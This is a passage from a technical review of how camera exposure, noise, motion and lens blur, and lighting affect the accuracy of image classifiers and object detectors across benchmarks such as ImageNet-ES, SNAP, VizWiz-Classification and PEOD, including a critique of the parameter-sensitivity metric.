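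Half of the pictures form a validation set, photographed with 64 manual camera settings, and the other half form a test set, photographed with 27. The camera also took five automatic shots of every picture under each lighting condition. There are 202,000 captures in total.

The 27 test settings in ImageNet-ES combine three ISO values (250, 2000 and 16,000), three shutter times (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 s) and three f-numbers (5, 9 and 16). The brightest combination is about 17 stops brighter than the darkest. The steps between settings are coarse, whereas SNAP changes exposure one stop at a time.

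The table gives top-1 accuracy for 11 models. The last column uses the manual setting at which each model scored highest in the test itself.

| Model | Original files | Automatic exposure | All 27 settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50, robust training | 87.0% | 53.3% | 61.4% | 84.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 87.6% | 41.1% | 54.3% | 83.3% |
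| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3% | 62.0% | 66.2% | 86.8% |
| SwinV2-T | 90.7% | 54.2% | 63.1% | 86.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP-b | 94.3% | 66.3% | 71.0% | 92.7% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-b | 93.6% | 74.5% | 73.9% | 92.2% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

At the best setting, every model comes within about six points of its accuracy on the original files. Photographing a screen therefore need not reduce accuracy much by itself, and most of the loss across the 27 settings comes from exposure and its side effects. The best-setting figures are somewhat too high, though, because Baek and colleagues picked the settings after seeing the test results.

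As in SNAP, the models with the most training data generally lost the least accuracy. But DINOv2-b, with 90 million parameters and 142 million training images, did better than OpenCLIP-b, which is about the same size and was trained on two billion images. SNAP's thresholds of 200 million parameters and 400 million images therefore describe its 23 models but are not a general requirement.

Eight of the 11 models were less accurate on automatic exposures than on average across all 27 manual settings, even though many of the manual frames were very dark or very bright. Baek and colleagues conclude that automatic exposure suits human taste rather than models. This can hardly be the whole explanation, because most of the photographs with Exif data in the common datasets were taken with automatic exposure, so a model trained on ImageNet should be able to handle it.

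Photographing a screen may have caused the camera's meter to set the wrong exposure. For instance, if the frame included much of the dark room, a meter that averaged over the whole frame would have overexposed the screen. The set-up can greatly affect accuracy. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) tested a nearly identical group of models on automatic exposures of 20 printed pictures, and the average accuracy was 28% in one set-up and 88% in another.

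With automatic exposure, switching off the ceiling lamps changed accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 points in the four models for which Baek and colleagues give figures. At a fixed manual setting, the largest change was 18.2 points. These results are weak evidence of how lighting affects accuracy in a real room, because the camera photographed images on a screen, which produces its own light. The lamps can add glare to the screen but cannot cast shadows on the objects pictured.

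### Corruption in software

The usual software test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at five levels of severity. Anyone can repeat the test exactly without a camera. Other researchers soon made similar versions of COCO and driving datasets.

The severity levels are not a reliable measure of how much a corruption changes an image. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) applied the same corruptions to COCO pictures and measured how much each level changed the pixels. One of their measures was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic scale on which a lower number means a larger change. At level 3, the brightness corruption scored 12.9 decibels and JPEG compression scored 26.7, so brightness produced about 24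 times as much squared pixel error. For one corruption, a change in colour saturation, level 3 was milder than level 2.

Pixel error is a poor measure of how hard an image is to classify. Brightening a picture evenly changes every pixel but preserves the outlines, whereas a blur with less pixel error may remove them. A finding that a model tolerates brightness level 3 better than blur level 3 is therefore a comparison between two arbitrary amounts of distortion.

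More fundamentally, editing a finished JPEG cannot add the right photon noise or restore clipped detail. The error in the noise can be large. A pixel that collected 1600 photons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 40. Cutting the exposure time by four stops would leave 100 photons and a ratio of 10. Darkening the finished file by the same amount leaves the ratio near 40, apart from rounding, so the edited picture is less noisy than a real underexposed photograph.

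Brightening a photograph in software causes the opposite error, leaving it noisier than a longer exposure would have been. A pixel that collected 100 photons keeps a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 however much an editor brightens the file. A software edit therefore resembles a change of ISO more than a change of shutter time or aperture.

Rounding also permanently removes tonal detail. In the earlier gamma example, five stops less light squeezed the tones from black to mid-grey into about two dozen levels. Brightening that file by five stops spreads those levels over a range of 117, about five apart, so the smooth shading on a cup turns into bands.

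Defocus and motion blur depend on each object's distance and movement, which a JPEG doesn't record, so blurring the whole picture evenly doesn't reproduce either one. Becker and colleagues point out that a detector that works on pictures with artificial Gaussian blur may still fail on pictures with real defocus or motion blur, even when they look much alike.

### Do gains on ImageNet-C carry over to real captures?

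Baek and colleagues trained ResNet-50 further on 1000 ImageNet pictures, using only crops, resizing and flips to vary them. It scored 51.0% on ImageNet-C, which tests classifiers on software distortions, and 49.6% on ImageNet-ES, which tests them on changes made with a camera. They then repeated the training with several kinds of digital distortion, including AugMix and DeepAugment, two methods for making classifiers more robust. The score on ImageNet-C rose to 57.4%, but the score on ImageNet-ES was 49.1%.

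This small experiment tested only one old network, and the results table contains a possible counterexample. The ResNet-50 with robust training also used AugMix and DeepAugment, and it beat the plain version by 11 points across the 27 settings. But according to Baek and colleagues, it was also trained on the much larger ImageNet-21K, so either could explain its advantage. Digital distortion may help when applied throughout training on a large dataset but not in a short extra round of training on 1000 pictures.

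Im, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement Plasticity*, applied the edits after training. Their model, CLIP ViT-B/16, scored 87.6% on Tiny-ImageNet and 49.0% on the automatic exposures in ImageNet-ES. Seven methods that use several altered copies of each new picture to adapt the model's predictions to it raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES to between 53% and 58%. Adding copies with different hue, saturation and brightness lowered the accuracy of all seven by 0.3 to 8.1 points.

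Im and colleagues think this confirms that digital edits cannot reproduce a change of camera settings. The result fits that view but doesn't prove it, because the extra copies with odd colours may have confused the adaptation methods even if the original file still contained enough information to recognise the object.

### Photographs by blind people

SNAP and ImageNet-ES contain real camera effects, but researchers chose the settings. In *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari used photographs with unplanned flaws. Their test set, VizWiz-Classification, contains 8900 phone photographs taken by blind people who wanted to know what was in front of the camera. The photographs cover 200 ImageNet categories. Many show more than one object, so a model's answer counts as correct if it matches any of the photograph's labels.

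For 7147 of the pictures, they had judgements of quality from five crowdworkers, and they counted a flaw as present if at least two workers had marked it. They then tested 100 classifiers and fitted a straight line to the models' scores on clean and flawed pictures. The average gap between that line and equal accuracy was as follows:

| Flaw | Pictures | Accuracy gap to clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
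| Too dark | 287 | 5.3 points |
| Blurred | 2528 | 6.0 points |
| Badly framed | 3755 | 7.5 points |
| Too bright | 320 | 11.1 points |
| Rotated | 1112 | 14.6 points |
| Obscured | 169 | 17.5 points |

Here too much light hurts classifiers about twice as much as too little, the reverse of the SNAP result. The two results may not really conflict, though. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari caution that the dark and bright groups are small, and the groups also show different objects. Bright pictures may also be badly framed or blurred, so the gap for that group doesn't measure the effect of exposure alone.

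The selection of pictures probably matters too, because a photograph could enter the dataset only if at least two of five sighted people had named a relevant object in their captions. Pictures too dark for anyone to make out would mostly have failed this test. The 287 dark photographs are therefore mild cases, nearer to SNAP's −2 than to its −5, and a small loss on them is consistent with SNAP's results. Since people could see the objects in these photographs, the remaining loss is unlikely to come from missing information.

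The table's clean and flawed groups overlap. "No flaws" was one of the options, and it too needed only two votes, so a picture could count as both. The dataset has 3949 clean pictures and 5193 flawed ones, but only 7147 pictures have judgements, so at least 1995 are in both groups. This overlap probably makes the gaps look smaller than they are.

Even so, the flaws explain only a minor part of the models' loss in performance. The average gap between ImageNet and the flawed pictures was 41.9 points, and the gap between ImageNet and the clean pictures was 31.6, so about three quarters of the loss occurs without any recognised flaw. The objects, viewpoints and clutter in blind people's homes differ from those in ImageNet, and correcting the exposure would not remove those differences.

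The same background gap complicates a comparison with ImageNet-C. Models scored 32 points lower on the bright VizWiz pictures than on ImageNet-C's artificially brightened ones, but this is hardly more than the gap for clean pictures. The difference is therefore weak evidence that artificial brightening is a poor substitute for real brightness.

The slope is better evidence because it compares models with one another. Across 90 models, each extra point on ImageNet-C was associated with only 0.56 extra points on the flawed photographs. The 60 models trained specifically for robustness did no better on VizWiz than expected from their ImageNet accuracy. The ten models trained on more data did 3.7 points better than expected, which is consistent with the benefit of large datasets in SNAP.

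### How old the tested models are

All of these results describe models that are now several years old. The classifiers in SNAP range from VGG-16 (2015) to CLIP models from a 2024 paper. Those in ImageNet-ES date from 2016 to 2023, and the newest that Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari name are from 2022. Some recent studies also use old models. Im and colleagues tested a 2021 version of CLIP, and Yuan and colleagues tested almost the same models as ImageNet-ES so that their scores would be comparable with earlier ones.

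*Learning to See through Illumination Extremes with Event Streaming* (2026) tests newer models, but they are vision-language models that answer questions about a picture. It compares LLaVA-7B, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny and InternVL3-8B with a new model that also receives data from an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel. On multiple-choice questions about scenes in extreme light, the new model was 8.4% more accurate than the next best, a 7-billion-parameter baseline. In one published example, the baseline answered correctly only when the light was close to normal. The new model's developers made the comparison, and the other models are all small.

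None of these studies tested the large commercial systems of 2026. Large models and datasets had an advantage in SNAP, which suggests that these systems would lose less accuracy than ResNet-50 or VGG-16 did. They may still lose some, since even CLIP ConvNeXt-XXL, which was trained on two billion images, did worse at extreme exposures than at normal exposure.

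## Object detectors under changing exposure and light

A classifier can label a whole picture correctly by recognising one cup on a table, but a detector has to find and label every cup. If glare hides three of five white cups, the classifier may still be right, while the detector misses more than half of the objects.

Detection depends on the exposure at each object, which can be wrong even when the picture's average brightness is right. Suppose half of a frame shows a sunlit street with a raw value of 0.38, and the other half shows a shaded pavement at 0.02. The average is 0.20, so a camera meter with that target would leave the exposure alone, but the pavement and anyone on it would be more than three stops darker than the target. Andreopoulos and Tsotsos (2012), in *On Sensor Bias in Experimental Methods*, also found that individual colour channels easily saturate in typical indoor scenes,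 so a strongly coloured object can lose detail even in moderate light.

### A grid of shutter times and gains

Andreopoulos and Tsotsos photographed unchanging scenes at every combination of eight shutter times and eight gain levels for each lighting condition. They used the pictures to test algorithms that predate neural detectors. Some of these find interest points, such as corners and blobs that a program can match between pictures, and others estimate which parts of a picture stand out (saliency).

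The scoring method used one picture as the target and measured how well an algorithm found the target's features in the other pictures. This tests consistency rather than correctness, because an algorithm that found the same useless points every time would score well. According to a later summary by Tsotsos and colleagues, each interest-point algorithm worked well in an orderly region of the grid, but the region's shape differed between algorithms. Some of the worst results for saliency came from automatic exposure and gain.

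In *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms*, Wu and Tsotsos (2017) used the same kind of grid for object detection, to prepare for a program that chooses camera settings. They photographed a bicycle, a bottle, a chair, a potted plant and a television at seven light levels from 50 to 3200 lux, with 64 combinations of shutter time and gain, for a total of 2240 pictures.

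The experiment tested four detectors trained on VOC2007. The deformable part model (DPM) matches templates of an object's parts, using the directions of edges in the picture. The bag-of-words detector (BoW) counts recurring local patterns. R-CNN and SPP-net are early neural detectors. At any one light level, all four worked with only some combinations of exposure time and gain, and these shifted towards longer exposures and higher gain as the light fell.

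Wu's (2017) thesis on the same experiment, *Active Control of Camera Parameters and Algorithm Selection for Object Detection*, gives the average precision (AP) for every combination at four light levels. Each score uses only five pictures, one per object, so the scores differ in large steps. They cluster at 0.27, 0.45, 0.55, 0.82 and 1.00, which appear to correspond to one, two, three, four and five correct detections with no false alarm ranked above them. The table counts how many of the 64 combinations reached 0.27 and how many reached 0.55.

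| Detector | 50 lux, AP ≥ 0.27 | 50 lux, AP ≥ 0.55 | 3200 lux, AP ≥ 0.27 | 3200 lux, AP ≥ 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPM | 56 | 7 | 61 | 20 |
| BoW | 16 | 0 | 55 | 19 |
| R-CNN | 16 | 8 | 58 | 37 |
| SPP-net | 17 | 8 | 58 | 41 |

Wu and Tsotsos say DPM has the widest tolerance because its edge features depend less on overall brightness. The counts support the claim of widest tolerance only if detecting any object is enough. In dim light, DPM detected at least one object at nearly every setting, but it detected most of the objects at no more settings than the neural detectors did. In bright light, it detected most of them at about half as many settings as the neural detectors.

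The best settings also differed between detectors. At 200 lux, DPM did best at about 19 ms with 6 decibels of gain, BoW at 22 ms with 9 decibels, and R-CNN at 12 ms with 12 decibels. Six decibels of gain doubles the signal, so the three settings span only about three quarters of a stop in brightness. Each score comes from only five pictures, so detecting one more bottle can change which setting ranks first. The general shift in best settings with light level is much better supported than any detector's exact optimum.

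The shortest listed shutter time, 0.016 ms, is probably shorter than the camera's true shortest exposure. It is nearly eight stops below the next listed time. With this shutter time and no gain, R-CNN scored 0.82 at 3200 lux. It scored zero at 50 lux with the longest shutter time and no gain, although the sensor should have collected about 20 times as much light there, according to the listed times.

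### Sorting COCO photographs by their settings

Wu and Tsotsos suspected that uneven training data had made the neural detectors' results inconsistent. In 2019, Tsotsos and colleagues followed this up with four newer detectors trained on COCO: Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, YOLOv3 and RetinaNet. They sorted COCO test photographs into bins by shutter time and ISO and computed AP for each bin. In the bins with the shortest exposures, the scores agreed with the detectors' published results. In the other bins, the scores varied widely, following a similar pattern for all four detectors.

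This is weak evidence that shutter time or ISO affects detection. The test uses the same wide shutter bins as the COCO audit, and nearly 90% of the photographs fall in the bin for exposures up to 1/8 s. It therefore cannot show whether a detector does worse at 1/15 s than at 1/1000 s.

The remaining bins contain too few photographs. Tsotsos and colleagues had light levels for 2957 test photographs. If about 10% of those lie outside the crowded bins, some 300 photographs are spread across about 60 bins. That averages five per bin to cover COCO's 80 object categories, so one difficult photograph can sharply lower a bin's score.

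The photographs in different bins also show different scenes. A half-second exposure is more likely to show a night street or a dim interior than a football match. Tsotsos and colleagues suggest that all four detectors might find the same bins difficult because they had trained on the same data, but all four were also tested on the same few pictures. Tsotsos and colleagues also caution that the types and numbers of objects and the small bins may explain part of the fluctuation. Photographing one scene at many settings, as in the earlier grids, removes the difference in content.

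### What detectors lose on SNAP

SNAP does this on a larger scale, with two to five objects of the same kind in each scene. Kotseruba and Tsotsos report 16 detectors, but their appendix lists 17, from Faster R-CNN to YOLO12.

Their main measure is optimal localisation-recall-precision (oLRP). AP at a fixed overlap threshold gives the same credit to a perfect box as to one that barely passes. The LRP error, which dates from *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018), also charges for imprecise boxes. Overlap is the area that the detector's box and the annotator's box share, divided by the area that they cover together (intersection over union, IoU). As *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) defines it,

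LRP = [Σ (1 − IoU) / (1 − τ) + FP + FN] / (TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of correct boxes, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed objects. The sum runs over the correct boxes, and τ is the smallest overlap that counts as correct, usually 0.5. A score of 0 means the detector found every object with a perfect box, and a score of 1 means no box matched any object.

Suppose a scene has five bottles. A detector finds three with overlaps of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, misses two and draws one false box. The imprecise boxes contribute (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 0.5 = 1.2, and the two misses and the false box contribute 3. Dividing the total of 4.2 by 6 (four boxes plus two missed bottles) gives an LRP of 0.70. The separate components are an average placement error of 0.2, a false-alarm rate of 25% (one of four boxes) and a miss rate of 40% (two of five bottles).

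Changing the confidence threshold changes which boxes count as detections. oLRP is the lowest LRP across all thresholds, so it measures performance at a threshold chosen using the correct answers. A deployed detector with a fixed threshold may do worse, especially if bad exposure lowers its confidence.

On SNAP, every detector's oLRP, an error score, worsened towards both ends of the exposure range. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found the decline more pronounced than in classification and already visible within the well-exposed range of −2 to +2. The two declines can only be compared roughly, because the classification curve shows accuracy rather than error. A clearer difference is that overexposure hurt detectors more than underexposure did, whereas classifiers did worse on underexposed pictures.

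The number of objects in each scene may explain both differences. As exposure rises, white cups clip before dark ones. A classifier can still label the image correctly if one cup is recognisable, but a detector misses each cup that has merged with the background. Kotseruba and Tsotsos did not test this explanation, and their rule of discarding nearly white frames also changes which objects remain at the brightest offsets.

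Missed objects were the largest source of error. Errors from false alarms and badly placed boxes rose at extreme exposures but stayed fairly low. Kotseruba and Tsotsos call the missed objects "misclassifications" and suspect that they stem from the detectors' backbones, the core image-processing networks, most of which were pretrained on ImageNet. They note that the miss rate follows the pattern of classification accuracy across exposures.

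But the miss rate counts a cup as missed both when the detector draws no box around it and when it draws a well-placed box but labels it "bowl". Counting the boxes that overlap the right objects, regardless of label, would separate the two cases. Without that count, the evidence is consistent with a failure either to locate objects or to classify them correctly.

More training data and larger models seem to help detectors, as they do classifiers, though the comparison is less clear. The best detector, DETA Swin-L, was trained on COCO and Objects365, which has 600,000 images and 10 million boxes. OWL-ViT, which has a large CLIP backbone, had a flatter curve than most but a higher error overall. Kotseruba and Tsotsos cite RT-DETR as a counterexample, saying it matched DETA after training only on COCO. However, the file name of one RT-DETR version in their appendix indicates that it was also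 trained on Objects365, so the counterexample holds only if they meant another version.

The main text and appendix of the SNAP paper give opposite results for whether detectors had higher AP on SNAP or COCO. The main text puts average AP 15 to 20% higher on COCO and attributes this to SNAP's simple, uncluttered scenes. But simple scenes should raise AP on SNAP, and the appendix does put it higher there, so the main text has probably swapped the two names. If so, detectors scored better on SNAP than on COCO even with SNAP's badly exposed frames included. A high average on easy scenes can still hide a steep loss at extreme exposures.

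### Driving in the dark

Road scenes add movement, headlights and distant objects. Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*, tested detectors on PEOD, a dataset of driving sequences recorded between 4 a.m. and midnight. A beam splitter gave an ordinary camera and an event camera the same view. In poor light, the annotators drew boxes on pictures reconstructed from the event data, so the labels include objects that are invisible in the ordinary picture. If the annotators had used only the ordinary pictures, these objects would have gone unlabelled, and a detector would not be penalized for missing them.

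Feng and Zhou count a frame as overexposed if at least 10% of its pixels are brighter than 250 on the 0–255 scale. They count any remaining frame as low light if at least 95% of its pixels are darker than 30. Under a simple gamma curve, a value of 30 is more than four stops below mid-grey, so the low-light frames are dark images and not just images of dim places.

The table gives AP for YOLOv8x, a detector for ordinary images, before and after further training on 59,628 PEOD frames. The last column gives AP for EvRT-DETR, which uses only the event data.

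| Frames | Number | YOLOv8x, COCO training | YOLOv8x, further training on PEOD | EvRT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well lit | 2817 | 37.8% | 39.7% | 42.0% |
| Low light | 8161 | 9.0% | 21.3% | 27.2% |
| Overexposed | 681 | 37.8% | 23.8% | 23.5% |

Further training added 12.3 points in low light but only 1.9 in good light. Learning PEOD's roads and categories should raise both scores, so most of the low-light gain probably comes from training on night driving. A large gap remains between the two conditions, and some of it may be due to harder scenes at night, since the dark and bright frames come from different places and the event detector also does worse at night.

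The detector trained only on COCO did as well on overexposed frames as on well-lit ones. This does not contradict SNAP, because the overexposed frames mostly show bright days with a clipped sky, lamps or tunnel exits, and the road users remain visible. Further training lowered the detector's score on these frames by 14 points. Feng and Zhou suggest that such frames were rare in the training data, in which case training to improve detection in one lighting condition made it worse in another.

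As on SNAP, detectors missed many objects. In low light, YOLOv8x with PEOD training found 57% of the objects and EvRT-DETR found 73%. They found 38% and 69% of people, and 3% and 30% of people smaller than 32 × 32 pixels. Some of the missed objects were detected, but with confidence below the threshold. When Feng and Zhou lowered the threshold from 0.1 to 0, the AP of YOLOv8x in low light rose from 21.3% to 24.5%.

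To compare light levels on the same scenes, they darkened six brighter sequences in software. They converted each frame to linear values, reduced the number of photons, added photon and read noise, and applied up to four stops of gain. The result is much closer to a real dark exposure than lowering the pixel values would be. In their simulated sensor, a mid-grey surface initially yields about 1800 electrons and a signal-to-noise ratio of 42. Three stops less light leaves 225 electrons and a ratio of 14, and six stops less leaves 28 electrons and a ratio of about 4.

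YOLOv8x kept 87% of its AP after three stops of simulated darkening, when gain had restored the brightness and the picture was only noisier. It kept 36% after six stops, when the picture was also two stops too dark, and 18% after seven. The simulation may overstate the loss. PEOD's real low-light frames are 6.7 stops darker than its well-lit ones, yet the detector's AP on them is 54% of its well-lit AP. Feng and Zhou think the real camera could compensate further than their simulated one, and that lamps and headlights kept parts of the real scenes visible.

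Darkening an image in software doesn't reproduce the motion blur caused by a longer exposure. In PEOD's real low-light frames, YOLOv8x found 43% of medium-sized objects that hardly moved in the image, but only 19% of those that moved more than 20 pixels per frame. Motion blur is a likely cause, but it may not be the only one, because the detector also found just 11% of such fast objects in well-lit frames, where exposures should be shorter. The 11% figure comes from only 114 objects. Fast-moving objects in a driving video are also often close to the car and partly outside the frame, which may make them harder to detect.

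There is little evidence on how real changes in shutter time affect detectors in traffic scenes. For *PaniCar* (2025), a study of emergency lights and driver-assistance systems, researchers filmed a car in the dark at ten shutter times from 1/500 to 1/30 s. Faster R-CNN's confidence score for the car varied over a wider range at slower shutter speeds. The test used one car and one phone, and it measured confidence rather than missed detections. A slower shutter also admits more light from the flashing lamps, so blur is not the only possible explanation for the wider range.

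Detectors can miss objects when the light changes faster than the camera can adjust. Feng and Zhou rendered a drive out of a dark tunnel, using a camera whose automatic exposure lagged behind the change in light. At the exit, 35% of the pixels clipped, and YOLOv8x found none of the three labelled vehicles, while EvRT-DETR found two. Exposure does not explain all the misses, because YOLOv8x did not recognise one of the vehicles, a dump truck, at any point in the drive.

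## Equal brightness from different camera settings

Models lose accuracy on badly exposed photographs. A separate claim is that their predictions change between photographs that look alike to a person. For example, two equally bright pictures of a cup, taken with different camera settings, may differ only in faint noise or in the sharpness of the background. If a classifier labels one "cup" and the other "bowl", bad exposure can't explain the different labels.

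### Parameter sensitivity

Kotseruba and Tsotsos make this claim about every model they tested on SNAP. Their measure, parameter sensitivity (PS), takes three steps:

1. Put all images of one scene with the same EV offset into a group.
2. In each group, divide the standard deviation σ of the model's scores by their mean μ.
3. Report the percentage of groups in which σ/μ exceeds 1.

PS for top-1 accuracy was over 20% for some classifiers and nearly 10% for the five most accurate. It was high even on well-exposed images, which most resemble the training data.

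SNAP's grid has 35 combinations of ISO and f-number, and at normal exposure each has a matching shutter time at both light levels, 1000 lux and 10 lux. A group at normal exposure could therefore hold up to 70 images, though the published images average about 27 per group if the offsets run from −5 to +8. Each group mixes images from the two light levels, which have separate white balances and differ by perhaps half a stop. Calculating PS separately for each light level would remove these differences.

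### What the ratio counts

The threshold of 1 has a consequence that Kotseruba and Tsotsos do not discuss. The derivation here is not theirs, but it needs only their definition and the fact that a classifier's answer to one image is either right (1) or wrong (0). If a share p of the images in a group is right, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), so

σ/μ = √(p(1−p)) / p = √((1−p)/p)

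This exceeds 1 only if p is below one half. A classifier that gets 40% of the images in a group wrong is inconsistent, but PS excludes the group.

The table shows this for a group of ten images. The last column gives a more direct measure, the flip rate, which is the share of image pairs in the group where the classifier is right on one and wrong on the other. If the classifier is right on k of n images, the flip rate is 2k(n−k) / (n(n−1)).

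| Right answers out of 10 | σ/μ | Counts towards PS | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | no | 0% |
| 9 | 0.33 | no | 20% |
| 6 | 0.82 | no | 53% |
| 5 | 1.00 | no | 56% |
| 4 | 1.22 | yes | 53% |
| 1 | 3.00 | yes | 20% |
| 0 | undefined | presumably not | 0% |

Nine right answers and one right answer are equally consistent, yet PS counts only the group with one. (If the software divides by n − 1 when it calculates the standard deviation, the group with five right answers counts too.)

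PS can therefore rank models in the wrong order. Suppose one classifier gets six images right in every group of ten. Its PS is 0%, although its flip rate is 53%. A second classifier gets all ten right in 90% of the groups and four right in the rest. Its PS is 10%, but its flip rate is about 5% and its accuracy is 94%, compared with 60% for the first.

None of this refutes the finding that classifiers are inconsistent. A PS of nearly 10% means that in nearly 10% of the groups the model was right at least once but on fewer than half of the images. PS leaves out groups where the model made some errors but was right on at least half of the images, so the share of groups with some disagreement is probably higher. But PS can't support a comparison between models, or between exposures, that differ in accuracy, because a less accurate model will usually have more groups below one half, whether or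 not it is more erratic.

The same problem affects the vision-language models. DeepSeek-VL-7B was very consistent when it chose the object's name from a list, but its PS was 10 to 20% on the other questions. Qwen2-VL-7B had the lowest PS of all the models when it named objects without a list, and its PS was 15 to 20% on other questions. Kotseruba and Tsotsos call the pattern unpredictable, but differences in question difficulty may explain some of it.

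For detectors, the threshold has the opposite effect. oLRP is an error score between 0 and 1, and for any such score σ/μ can exceed 1 only if the mean is below one half, so PS can flag only groups in which the detector's average error is low. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found low PS for oLRP as a whole but nearly 20% for missed objects in some detectors, and concluded that localisation fluctuates less.

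The formula is biased towards that conclusion. Suppose a detector misses half of the objects in one image out of ten and none in the others. The mean miss rate is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 3. If its placement error is 0.1 in nine images and 0.5, the largest error at which a box still counts, in the tenth, the ratio is only 0.86, because even good boxes have some error, which keeps the mean from getting close to zero.

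PS also lacks a baseline for random variation between shots. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) photographed a water bottle twice with a phone, about a second apart, without anyone touching the phone. The classifier MobileNetV2 labelled one picture "water bottle" and the other "bubble". SNAP's procedure photographs each combination of settings once, so some of the disagreement within its groups may come from random noise that also occurs between shots with identical settings. Repeating a few shots per scene would measure this noise, and the flip rate between repeats could then be subtracted from the flip rate between settings.

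### Noise without blur

With the light and the brightness of the picture both fixed, no camera setting can change alone. Still objects make the problem easier, because the shutter time can then change without adding blur. SNAP already contains suitable pairs, all at an EV offset of 0 in its brighter light:

| First picture | Second picture | Main difference with still objects |
|---|---|---|
| f/8, 1/30 s, ISO 100 | f/8, 1/2000 s, ISO 6400 | noise |
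| f/5.6, 1/60 s, ISO 100 | f/22, 1/4 s, ISO 100 | depth of field and diffraction |

Kotseruba and Tsotsos report only the pooled figure, so their results don't show which of these differences changes a model's answers. Anyone with the images and models could find out without taking new photographs.

In Feng and Zhou's simulated darkening, the closest controlled result for noise, YOLOv8x kept 87% of its average precision after an eightfold cut in photons. The first pair in the table differs by a factor of 64, which could make the loss larger, but SNAP's objects are large and uncluttered, which could make it smaller. A detector could also lose some objects and gain others with hardly any change in its average precision.

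### Motion blur

SNAP's objects are still, so its images cannot show motion blur. Lin, Mullins and colleagues (2024) simulated this blur for driving cameras in *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications*. Their program smears a picture along a line. The length of the smear is the object's speed in the image times the exposure time. The program also adds lens blur, photon noise and sensor noise. They ran it on a picture of a stop sign at three sizes and recorded the confidence of the detector YOLOv5m.

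When only the speed varied, confidence stayed high up to about 200 pixels per second for a sign 32 pixels wide and about 600 for one 50 pixels wide, then dropped steeply. If the exposure was 30 ms, which Lin and colleagues treat as standard, these speeds would have blurred the signs by 6 and 18 pixels, or 19% and 36% of their width. This comparison isolates the effect of blur better than any other in the study, because brightness and noise stay nearly the same as speed increases.

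When the smallest sign moved at 200 pixels per second, the longest exposure time that worked well fell from 75 to 20 ms. For a sign 100 pixels wide, it fell only from 84 to 78 ms, because clipping already limited the exposure to about that length. Reading the word on the sign was harder than detecting the sign. For the largest sign, the limit for text recognition fell from 80 to 43 ms.

Lin and colleagues attribute the failure on the small sign to a blur of more than 60 pixels at 30 ms, which would be wider than the sign. But at 200 pixels per second, the blur over 0.03 s is 6 pixels. Their broader point still holds, since 6 pixels is a much larger share of a small sign than of a large one.

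The formula for the smear also implies that, as a share of an object's length, the smear is speed × exposure time / length, whatever the distance. A car 4.9 m long crossing the view at 50 km/h smears over 8.5% of its length in 30 ms. A person half a metre wide, running across at 10 km/h, smears over 17% of their width in the same time, and so loses more detail relative to their size than the car does at five times the speed.

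These results come from one picture of one stop sign, tested with one detector. A stop sign's bold outline and large letters also make it easy to detect, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to pedestrians. Still, the experiment helps explain why a shorter exposure at a higher ISO can be a good choice for a small, fast object but a bad one for a parked car.

### Aperture and lens blur

Out-of-focus blur grows in proportion to the aperture's diameter, so it is four times as wide at f/5.6 as at f/22, and four times as wide at f/1.4 as at f/5.6. The widest aperture in SNAP is f/5.6, which leaves out f/2.8 and f/4, two of the four most common apertures in the datasets that Kotseruba and Tsotsos audited. SNAP therefore provides little evidence about portraits with blurred backgrounds.

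Most of the related experiments concern imperfect lenses rather than depth of field. In *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023) applied the blur patterns of real lens errors to ImageNet pictures. These errors included astigmatism and coma, which gives points of light a comet-like tail. Many classifiers' accuracy on these pictures differed strongly from their accuracy under the simple disk-shaped blur common in software tests. A model's robustness to one kind of blur is therefore a poor guide to its robustness to another, even when the amount of blur is the same. Training with the lens patterns improved robustness on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

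Better optics don't always improve detection, though. The survey *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024) lists a test on 10,000 driving pictures in which a simulated three-element lens cut average precision from 61% to between 54% and 55%. In another listed test, most of six detectors scored slightly above their baseline with a lens error of half a wavelength. Lin and colleagues cite a simulation by Liu, Shah and colleagues (2023) in which average precision rose with sharpness. This fits the first result, but the simulation varied aperture and pixel size together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

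ImageNet pictures don't record distance, so the blur that Müller and colleagues added can't reproduce a sharp cup in front of a blurred keyboard. A direct test would place still objects at several distances, focus on one of them, and vary aperture and shutter time together to keep brightness constant at a fixed ISO. Scoring each object separately would show whether a model misses the blurred ones, or whether a blurred background helps it recognize the one in focus.

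### Same light, different processing

Two image files can differ even when the sensor received the same light. Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Generalization*, used ray tracing to build city scenes and passed the same scenes through simulated cameras, changing one part of the camera at a time. For each camera, they trained the detector Mask R-CNN from scratch on 3000 images and measured how well it found cars. Repeated training runs differed by less than 0.01 in average precision, so the experiment can detect fairly small effects.

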